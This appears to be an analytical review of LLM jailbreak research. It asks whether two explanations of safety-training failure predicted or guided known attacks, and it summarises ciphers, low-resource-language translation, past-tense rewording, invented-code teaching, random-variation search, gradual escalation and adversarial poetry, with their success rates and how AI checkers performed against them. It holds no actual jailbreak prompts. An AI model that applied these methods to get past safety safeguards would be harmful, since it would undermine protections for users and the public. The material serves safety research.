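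Because the model's harm and refusal signals are separate, researchers could compare the two explanations by measuring both for agreeing openings and for ciphers. If competing objectives explains a jailbreak, the harm signal should still appear, and some other part of the model's training should outweigh the refusal. In the simplest version of mismatched generalization, an unfamiliar code would keep the harm signal from appearing. If both attacks removed the refusal signal but not the harm signal, the two explanations would look more like two descriptions of a single mechanism.

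A persona prompt might also work by changing the character the model writes as. Wolf and colleagues made roughly this argument in 2023, treating a model's behaviour as a mixture of good and bad components. Applied to DAN, this idea refines the competing-objectives explanation by treating the effect of training to continue text as a tendency to stay in character.

But if a prompt brought out one generally bad character, that character should be willing to help with any kind of harm. Anil and colleagues' many-shot results only partly fit this idea, because varied demonstrations carried over to a new kind of harm much better than demonstrations of a single kind. A narrow set of examples may suggest a character with one vice, and a varied set may suggest one with no scruples, but the experiment didn't test this interpretation.

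### Are jailbreaks unavoidable?

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, used statistics to ask whether any safety training could rule out jailbreaks. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, which is the way the user asks for it. An attacker can change the query but not the concept. The researchers assume that harmful answers remain possible after safety training and that rewording can shift the probabilities of the answers by up to a distance ε. They then prove that

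chance of a jailbreak ≥ 1 − γ × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

Here n is the number of possible answers, and a is larger when more of them are harmful. Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. The factor γ measures how heavily training concentrates the model's behaviour in the region too safe for the attacker's shift to reach.

Suppose, for illustration, that the expression inside Φ equals 2, so Φ is about 0.977. If γ is 10, the chance of a jailbreak is at least 77%. If γ is 50, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Jailbreaks are therefore "unavoidable" only if safety training doesn't concentrate behaviour strongly enough in the safest region. The proof also assumes that an attacker can find wording that produces the shift, so it doesn't show which wording would work or why, and it doesn't favour either explanation.

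Su and colleagues also ran a training experiment that tests competing objectives more directly. Wei and colleagues had blamed part of the conflict on the penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model. Su and colleagues kept the penalty, but for harmful requests they measured the new model's distance from the earlier model's response to a safer version of the request, with a reminder about ethical standards added. If the original penalty helps jailbreaks work, this change should make them work less often.

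The change made attacks slightly less successful. Across ten attacks and a test with the plain requests, the average success rate on HarmBench fell from 42.0% to 37.0%. On 100 requests from AdvBench, it fell from 28.4% to 20.9%. Jailbreaks written by people also became less effective. Helpfulness on a standard test dropped slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6. When the researchers applied the change to all requests instead of only the harmful ones, the HarmBench average stayed between 41% and 45%, so the reduction seems to have come from how they treated harmful requests.

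This supports the competing objectives explanation with evidence from a change in training, which Wei and colleagues couldn't provide. The improvement was small, which suggests that the penalty is only part of the problem. After ordinary preference training, the model still answered 27.5% of the plain HarmBench requests, so the effect could be different in a model that refuses nearly all of them.

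### A third category, and attacks in combination

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* keeps both explanations and adds a third, lack of robustness, for areas where safety training had too few examples to make refusal reliable. It places adversarial suffixes in this third group and attacks that combine the other groups in a fourth.

Adding lack of robustness as a third category amounts to admitting that suffixes fit badly into the original two. But it is hard to distinguish from mismatched generalization, which means that safety training didn't cover an area, whereas lack of robustness means that it covered the area too sparsely. Nobody can tell which applies without access to the training data. The taxonomy sorts published attacks and includes no experiment that could show its categories to be wrong.

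*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, from April 2026, describes an experiment that its authors present as evidence for mismatched generalization. They attacked one model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, with three familiar techniques and combinations of them. One technique alone had a success rate of 14.3%, and all three together had a success rate of 71.4%.

The researchers prepared 70 prompts, but their rates match counts out of seven categories of harm, with one out of seven for the single technique and five out of seven for the combination. If we treat the two sets of seven as independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The researchers report results for only one of the three techniques used alone, so they haven't shown that the model could resist the other two. One pair of techniques also did as well as all three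 together.

Even a larger experiment of this kind wouldn't single out mismatched generalization as the cause. The researchers argue that the combination overloads the model's reasoning about safety, which is a different mechanism from a gap in training. One of their techniques also relies on the sort of educational excuse that they list under competing objectives. The result weakly supports Wei and colleagues' narrower 2023 prediction that combinations of simple attacks may be especially hard to stop.

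### Could any jailbreak count against the explanations?

Anyone who knows only that a jailbreak worked can apply both explanations to it. By definition, safety training didn't make the model refuse, so they can say that safety training failed to generalize to that input. Something in the model's training must also have made an answer likely, so they can say that a competing objective won.

Researchers' classifications of similar attacks show how loose the categories are. Jain and colleagues, like Wei and colleagues, classify asking the model to begin its reply by agreeing as a case of competing objectives. The 2025 taxonomy lists a version in which the attacker writes that opening directly into the reply under mismatched generalization. The difference has some basis, since only the first version relies on the model following an instruction, but in both the model then has to continue a reply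 that has begun by agreeing. The taxonomy also lists many-shot prompts under competing objectives, although hundreds of invented dialogues in a row are presumably unlike most of what safety training covered.

The best reply is that the explanations also lead to specific claims that can fail. For example, refusal might have carried over to the left-out symbols in the toy language, or changing the penalty might have had no effect on jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues' ablations could have shown that the wording of an opening or a rule made no difference. This reply works well for claims about what training contained or what a change to it would do, but it doesn't help when somebody merely attaches one of the labels to a finished prompt.

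A failed prediction doesn't always count against the general idea. Encoding only the request rarely worked in the 2023 tests, but encoding the reply as well worked much more often, so the failure didn't rule out mismatched generalization. Adding the encoded reply as a condition was reasonable, but a theory is hard to disprove if another condition can always be added after a failure.

Predictions about larger and more capable models face a similar problem. AISI's finding that more capable models were only slightly more resistant fits the claim that size alone won't remove competing objectives. But if the next model resists every attack that uses an agreeing opening, a defender of the theory can attribute that to better safety training. The prediction that new abilities create new gaps is easier to check. Su and colleagues describe a 2023 cipher attack that failed on smaller models and worked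 best on GPT-4.

The later tests cast the most doubt on the claim that safeguards may need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Companies often use classifiers smaller than the chatbot, and FAR.AI's combinations of public techniques failed against the two best-protected models it tested. If small classifiers did most of the blocking, a weaker model can protect a stronger one, at least from familiar attacks. But AISI's experts got past the safeguards of one of those two models, GPT-5.6, so the claim may still hold for attacks designed for a particular system. A developer could test the claim by putting classifiers of several sizes in front of the same chatbot and giving attackers equal time against each.

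## Did the explanations lead to jailbreaks nobody had found?

Competing objectives and mismatched generalization helped researchers design several effective jailbreaks, but in most cases somebody had already published a simpler version. The best candidate for a new kind of jailbreak is a 2024 attack that teaches the model an invented code inside the prompt. Its designers started from the idea that new abilities open new gaps in safety training, but concluded that mismatched generalization didn't fit what they saw. Neither explanation appears to have led to other important jailbreaks of the period, such as steering a model gradually over a conversation.

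### Guide, design aid or label

An explanation guides a discovery if researchers use it to decide where to look. It shapes the discovery if they are already building an attack and the explanation affects part of the design. It is only a label if they find the attack some other way and cite the explanation afterwards.

To tell these apart, we can look at the researchers' stated motive, the publication date, and whether a version of the attack was already public. None of this is conclusive. Researchers write introductions after they have their results, and may present a lucky guess as the product of a theory. Citing *Jailbroken* proves little, because researchers routinely cite well-known work. Dates are better at ruling out influence, since an attack circulating before July 2023 can't have come from a paper published that month. An earlier public version means the attack wasn't new, but the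 researchers may still have used theory to reach it.

### The theory's own attacks

Wei and colleagues say they used the two explanations to guide the design of their attacks. Their strongest prompts combined several techniques, most of them already known. The blogger midgleyc had listed encoded requests in December 2022, and a variant of the agreeing opening was already part of Dev Mode with Rant, one of the prompts they took from Jailbreak Chat. Combining techniques wasn't new either, because midgleyc had recommended it and the popular AIM prompt did it. Wei and colleagues combined them more systematically, and their prompts worked on Claude, where the public's role-play prompts almost always failed.

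The strongest candidate for a new attack in "Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" may be one that places the harmful request among unrelated harmless ones. It worked on 44% of the 32 test requests with GPT-4 and 47% with Claude v1.3, a higher rate than Base64 had on either model. The paper credits no earlier source for the attack, but a forum user could have tried it first.

Mismatched generalization also led the researchers to disguises that rarely worked. Removing the vowels from a request succeeded 16% of the time on GPT-4 and 6% on Claude, and replacing letters with similar-looking symbols succeeded 9% of the time on GPT-4 and 0% on Claude. The explanation helped the researchers choose what sort of input to try, but they still had to test each one to find out which worked.

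### The agreeing opening in the suffix search

Zou and colleagues published their suffix search later the same month. It searches for suffixes that make the chatbot begin its reply by agreeing. They cite both Wei and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues for this target, but only as a technique that works.

Their reason for expecting it to work resembles part of the competing objectives theory. But they could have reached it without the theory, because they knew the technique from handwritten jailbreaks. Two of them had also worked on the earlier experiments with pictures, where fixing the first token of the reply was often enough.

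The two papers appeared only weeks apart, so one is unlikely to have inspired all of the other, although drafts may have circulated earlier. At most, *Jailbroken* gave the attack's designers one more reason to choose their target.

### Ciphers

The influence is easier to trace in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023). They start from reports that models can read Morse code, ROT13 and Base64, and ask whether a cipher would therefore get past safety training conducted mainly in ordinary language. They cite Wei and colleagues for ROT13 and Base64. For Morse code they cite a March 2023 Twitter post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who had already presented Morse code as a jailbreak for GPT-4. So the explanation probably guided them, but to an area where at least one person had already found a jailbreak. Their account of their motive may also be partly hindsight,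 because it appears in a revised version that cites work from 2024.

Yuan and colleagues tested 199 requests in each of 11 categories, in Chinese and English. Each prompt told the model to act as a cipher expert, explained the cipher and gave three harmful examples written in it. With the most effective English encoding, GPT-4 gave unsafe replies 72.1% of the time on average, compared with 23.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, couldn't produce a sensible reply in Morse code, while 86% of a sample of GPT-4's replies were sensible. This supports the 2023 prediction that new abilities would create new gaps in safety.

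Mismatched generalization does not easily explain another of their results. In one version, the prompt told the model that it was an expert in an unnamed cipher, but the request, the examples and the reply were all in ordinary language. On requests about crime in English, GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to this version 70.9% of the time, within the range for the real ciphers (55.3% to 73.4%). When the prompt kept the harmful examples but dropped the expert role, the rate was only 1.0%.

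Yuan and colleagues suggest that models have a secret cipher of their own. A simpler reading is that much of the effect came from combining a role with harmful examples, which is closer to using a persona prompt than to exploiting a gap in safety training. If so, mismatched generalization led them to an effective attack but was a partly wrong explanation of why it worked.

### Languages with little training data

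Wei and colleagues named translation as a possible disguise but didn't include it among their 30 methods. Three months later, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) tested it in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. They used an online service to translate 520 requests from AdvBench into 12 languages, sent them to GPT-4, and translated the replies back.

| Languages | Requests answered in at least one language of the group |
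|---|---|
| Four with little available data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic | 79% |
| Four with a moderate amount, including Thai and Ukrainian | 22% |
| Four with a lot, including Italian and Arabic | 11% |
| English, for comparison | 1% |

The pattern is much as mismatched generalization would predict. Refusal carried over well to Italian, where fewer than 1% of requests succeeded, but not to Zulu, where 53% did. GPT-4 often could not understand Hmong and Guarani well enough to answer, so about two-thirds of its replies in those languages were unclear. The attack worked best in languages that GPT-4 could understand but had not learned to refuse reliably in.

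The success rates count any on-topic reply, useful or not. Souly and colleagues later failed to reproduce this study's 43% success rate for Scots Gaelic. The rates are therefore better evidence that refusal failed than that an attacker would have gained much.

Yong and colleagues present the weakness as a case of mismatched generalization from their introduction onwards, and say they tested whether safety measures generalize across languages. They were also concerned about unequal treatment of languages, which could have led them to the same experiment. The theory probably guided them, but this isn't certain because they don't describe how they got the idea.

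Their results also show how a general explanation can be useful after a company blocks particular attacks. On the same 520 requests, Base64 succeeded 0.2% of the time and the agreeing opening 2.5%, far below the rates Wei and colleagues had reported for an earlier version of GPT-4 on different requests. Yong and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added protections. Translation still worked, although it came from the same list of disguises as Base64.

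### The past tense

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) used a much slighter disguise. An AI model reworded 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests, 57% after one rewording, and 88% when each request was allowed up to 20 rewordings. The last figure was 65% under a different AI judge.

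Andriushchenko and Flammarion place their past-tense attack under mismatched generalization when they discuss related work. They don't explain how they found it, and they call the result "curious", so they seem to have used the explanation to classify the attack rather than to find it. They also acknowledge a precedent in Crescendo, a conversational attack that Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) had published three months earlier in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The last question in one Crescendo example was in the past tense, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that this step often worked without the conversation before it.

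Mismatched generalization gives little reason to expect the past tense in particular to work as a jailbreak. Past-tense English is ordinary text, and someone relying on this explanation would probably have expected refusal to carry over to it more easily than to another language. Yet research that Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite had found that safety training carries over well between languages. They suggest that a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages but has to represent different tenses differently. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

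The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests. When those refusals made up 5% of the training examples, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero, but the model refused 22% of harmless borderline requests, up from 3%. They take the lower success rate as confirmation of mismatched generalization. But training a model to refuse a particular attack will often help, whatever the reason for the weakness.

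Rewording requests in the future tense worked less well. The success rate was 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 53% for the past tense on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think that safety training may have included more harmful requests about the future, which would leave the expected kind of gap in the training examples. They also suggest that models may treat historical questions as less dangerous. If so, the models are applying a sensible distinction too broadly, and missing training examples are only part of the problem.

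### Invented codes

*Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) presents the strongest case of a new kind of jailbreak that came from theory. Earlier attacks used codes the model had already learned. Huang, Li and Tang made up random codes, taught them to the model through examples in the prompt, and then sent the request and received the answer in code.

They reasoned that stronger models are better at learning from examples, as the work on many-shot prompts had shown, and know more languages and codes. For the second point they cite Wei and colleagues, Yong and colleagues, and Yuan and colleagues. They combined the two abilities in an attack that they expected to adapt to stronger models. They say they were the first to use a model's ability to learn a code from the prompt in this way. Yuan and colleagues had tried made-up ciphers in 2023 without success, which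 they attributed to the ciphers' absence from pretraining.

The idea was closely related to earlier work. In June 2024, a group that included all three researchers behind *Jailbroken* had shown that someone allowed to fine-tune a model could teach it a cipher and use that to avoid detection. An ordinary chatbot user can't fine-tune the model this way, but other people were already thinking about teaching models new codes.

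The attack got harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 86.3% of 320 HarmBench requests, using up to 20 random codes per request. Eleven older encodings, each tried once, together succeeded on 20.9%. People checked every reply that an AI judge had marked as harmful and removed false positives. The extra attempts explain part of the difference, but Huang and colleagues report that even a single attempt beat the older methods on most models.

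Their claim that the attack gets stronger with more capable models has mixed support. In a test of 35 requests, the most capable model in a family tended to have the highest peak success rate. On the full set of 320, though, the attack succeeded more often on Claude 3 Haiku (82.1%) than on the larger Claude 3 Opus (78.1%), and more often on GPT-4o mini (64.1%) than on GPT-4o (59.1%).

Huang and colleagues also doubt that mismatched generalization is the cause. They propose "computational overload" instead, meaning that translating the code takes up so much of the model's capacity that it judges safety badly. Codes of moderate difficulty worked best, because models tended to refuse requests in easy codes and to write nonsense in response to hard ones. Harder codes lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test, so they did make other tasks harder. But the experiment can't distinguish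 between the two explanations, because mismatched generalization also predicts that safety training will carry over better to easy codes, which look more like plain English.

They also tested the prediction that safeguards may need to be as capable as the model they protect. They had three AI checkers screen the messages to and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without a checker, the model gave harmful answers to 73.8% of the requests.

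| Checker | Effect on the attack | Harmless coded requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Success rate fell by 9 percentage points | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Success rate fell to nearly zero | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Success rate fell by 10 percentage points | 0% |

The equally capable checker made fewer mistakes on harmless requests but stopped very few attacks, so matching the model's ability was not enough here. A checker trained specifically on coded messages might do better than these three, which relied on prompts.

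### Attacks that owe little to the theory

Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft designed Crescendo to start with a harmless question and escalate gradually, referring back to the model's own replies. They describe jailbreaks as narrowing the gap between what a model can do and what it will do. That description would fit any jailbreak and doesn't depend on either explanation. midgleyc's catalogue had included gradual escalation 16 months earlier. Wei and colleagues had tested only single prompts and listed the effectiveness of longer conversations as an open question, so they identified the topic but didn't predict the result.

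*Best-of-N* is an even clearer case of undirected search. The method makes random changes to a request, such as to its capitalization, until one version works. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes it as a strength that the method needs no information about the model's inner workings. The original work found that sampling several replies to each altered request was no more efficient than making a new alteration each time, but *Escaping Alignment* reports that sampling several replies can sometimes be more efficient.

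Someone could still call this mismatched generalization, since oddly capitalised text is probably rare in safety training. The label could also apply to speech. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) includes a test on Google's Gemini Flash, using a set of ready-made openings, in which spoken requests took an average of 3 attempts to reach a 50% success rate and typed requests took 63. Safety training may have covered speech less thoroughly, but the search would have run the same way if nobody had thought of that.

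PAIR, the best-known method for having one model write and revise jailbreaks for another, dates from October 2023. According to *LIAR* (2024), which presents a rival method, most of PAIR's success against GPT-3.5 came from sampling many first drafts rather than from revising them.

Many-shot jailbreaking also belongs here, because it grew out of longer context windows and not out of either explanation.

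### Poetry

*Jailbroken* includes an attack called "poems", which asked for several poems on harmless subjects and a prose answer to the harmful request. Wei and colleagues describe it as a mixture of unrelated requests and rules about style. It succeeded on four of 32 requests (12%) for both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. More than two years later, researchers reported a different attack, in which writing the request itself in verse could defeat many models. The "poems" results do not show whether a request in verse would have worked.

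On ChatGPT's first day, some members of the public presented forbidden requests as poems. But nobody seems to have measured the effect across many models until *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, most of whom worked at Icaro Lab or Sapienza University of Rome, wrote 20 poems by hand in English and Italian, each ending in an explicit instruction. They sent each poem once to 25 models, and the poems succeeded 62% of the time on average. All 20 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none on GPT-5 nano. The paper refers at one point to the "Top 20" poems, so the researchers may have chosen the best from a larger number.

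In a larger test, an AI model rewrote 1,200 benchmark requests as verse, using five of the handmade poems as style examples. The average success rate rose from 8.1% for the original requests to 43.1% for the verse versions. The effect varied widely by developer. For OpenAI's models the rate rose from 1.8% to 8.7%, and for Anthropic's from 2.1% to 5.2%. The rate fell slightly for Claude Haiku 4.5, so the word "universal" in the paper's title is too strong.

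All three AI judges were also among the 25 models tested, so they judged some of their own replies. People who labelled a sample of 600 replies largely agreed with the judges. The judges counted a reply as unsafe if the model willingly engaged with a harmful request, even if its answer wasn't useful.

The researchers introduce the idea of using verse with Plato, who wanted to exclude poets from his ideal city because he thought their language could distort judgment. They then state hypotheses and test them, so they didn't discover the jailbreak by chance while playing with a chatbot, though they don't describe any earlier experiments. In their review of related work, they cite Wei and colleagues, class changes of style as mismatched generalization, and call poetry a relatively unexplored example.

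The researchers probably chose poetry out of literary interest. Mismatched generalization would have given them just as much reason to start with legal prose, and they list bureaucratic and archaic writing among the styles to try next. That explanation mainly gave them a way to describe the result, though it may also have influenced the design by encouraging them to expect that verse would work.

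It also isn't clear that mismatched generalization explains why verse works. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the effects of metaphor, metre, unusual wording and storytelling. If storytelling is the main reason the poems work, they are a more elaborate form of the fictional scenes that users tried in 2022. In OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the smaller models resisted verse better, perhaps because they were less able to interpret the metaphors. But among Google's models, the smallest did almost as badly as the largest (64.8% against 66.7%).

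A month later, *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) described the poetry results as consistent with an earlier theoretical trend. It cited Wei and colleagues for the trend, which it summarised as safeguards failing to recognise harmful intent in styles other than instructional prose. Their 2023 explanation was broader and hadn't mentioned verse, so the later wording makes it sound more like a prediction of the poetry attack than it was.

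### The cases side by side

| Attack | Part played by the explanations | Main evidence | Earlier public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined prompts, Wei and colleagues | Guided | The researchers' own statement | Most ingredients, and prompts that combined techniques |
| Suffix search, Zou and colleagues | Shaped at most | Citations for the agreeing opening | The opening, in prompts written by hand |
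| Ciphers, Yuan and colleagues | Guided | Their research question | Encoded requests in 2022, Morse code in March 2023 |
| Rare languages, Yong and colleagues | Probably guided | Framed as a test of generalization | Translation named in *Jailbroken*, but not tested |
| Past tense, Andriushchenko and Flammarion | Label | Category assigned in related work | The last step of a Crescendo example |
| Invented codes, Huang and colleagues | Guided | Reasoning from models' growing abilities | None known for ordinary chatbot access |
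| Poetry, Bisconti and colleagues | Mainly a label | Opening on Plato, theory in related work | Forbidden requests as poems in 2022 |
| Crescendo, Russinovich and colleagues | No sign of any | A general intuition about jailbreaks | Gradual escalation in 2022 |
| Random variation, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* | No sign of any | The search needs no account of the model | Rewording and trying again |
| Many-shot prompts | No sign of any in the basic attack | Longer context windows prompted the work | Few-shot prompts in 2023 |

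### Would someone have found them anyway?

People didn't need the explanation to find cipher jailbreaks, because they were using encoded requests before it existed. They would probably have found the rare-language attack soon without it too. Yong and colleagues note that two other groups presented similar findings shortly after theirs. This shows that the attack didn't depend on one team, but those groups may also have read *Jailbroken*, so it doesn't show how long people would have taken without the theory. Yong and colleagues expected attackers to find it eventually, partly because mismatched generalization was already known and partly because translation tools were easy to use.

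How much time an explanation saves depends on how many people are searching. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 1,000 ways of disguising a request and that five of them work. Someone who tries them in random order, without repeats, will need on average

(1,000 + 1) / (5 + 1) ≈ 167

attempts to find the first. Now suppose that an explanation picks out 50 of the 1,000, including four that work. The average falls to 51/5, or about 10. A small team that tests 20 disguises a week would find one in half a week instead of eight weeks. A public that tests 2,000 a week would find one within a day either way. The explanation would still help a developer that wanted to find the weakness before release, when few people have access to the model.

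In FAR.AI's 2026 comparison, expert-guided attacks on Grok 4.5 succeeded far more often than random combinations of the same techniques, which gives some idea of how much guidance can help. But the experts drew on knowledge of what had worked before, and there is no evidence that either explanation gave them their advantage.

Undirected users would probably have taken longest to find invented codes. Forum users improved DAN by keeping each change that helped, but a model that has only partly learned a code mostly produces nonsense, so users can't tell whether they are on the right track. The prompts were also 25,000 to 50,000 tokens long, more than many models could accept in early 2023. A researcher who knew about both ciphers and many-shot prompts could have combined them by following midgleyc's old advice to mix categories, but there is no good way to estimate when that would have happened.

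Rewording a request in the past tense takes little skill, yet it took surprisingly long to become known as a jailbreak. Millions of people had been using chatbots for more than a year and a half, and the idea of mismatched generalization had been public for a year, before Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed how well the past tense worked alone. Users may have known about it without publishing it. Mismatched generalization left researchers with far too many kinds of wording to check and gave them no reason to start with verb tense.
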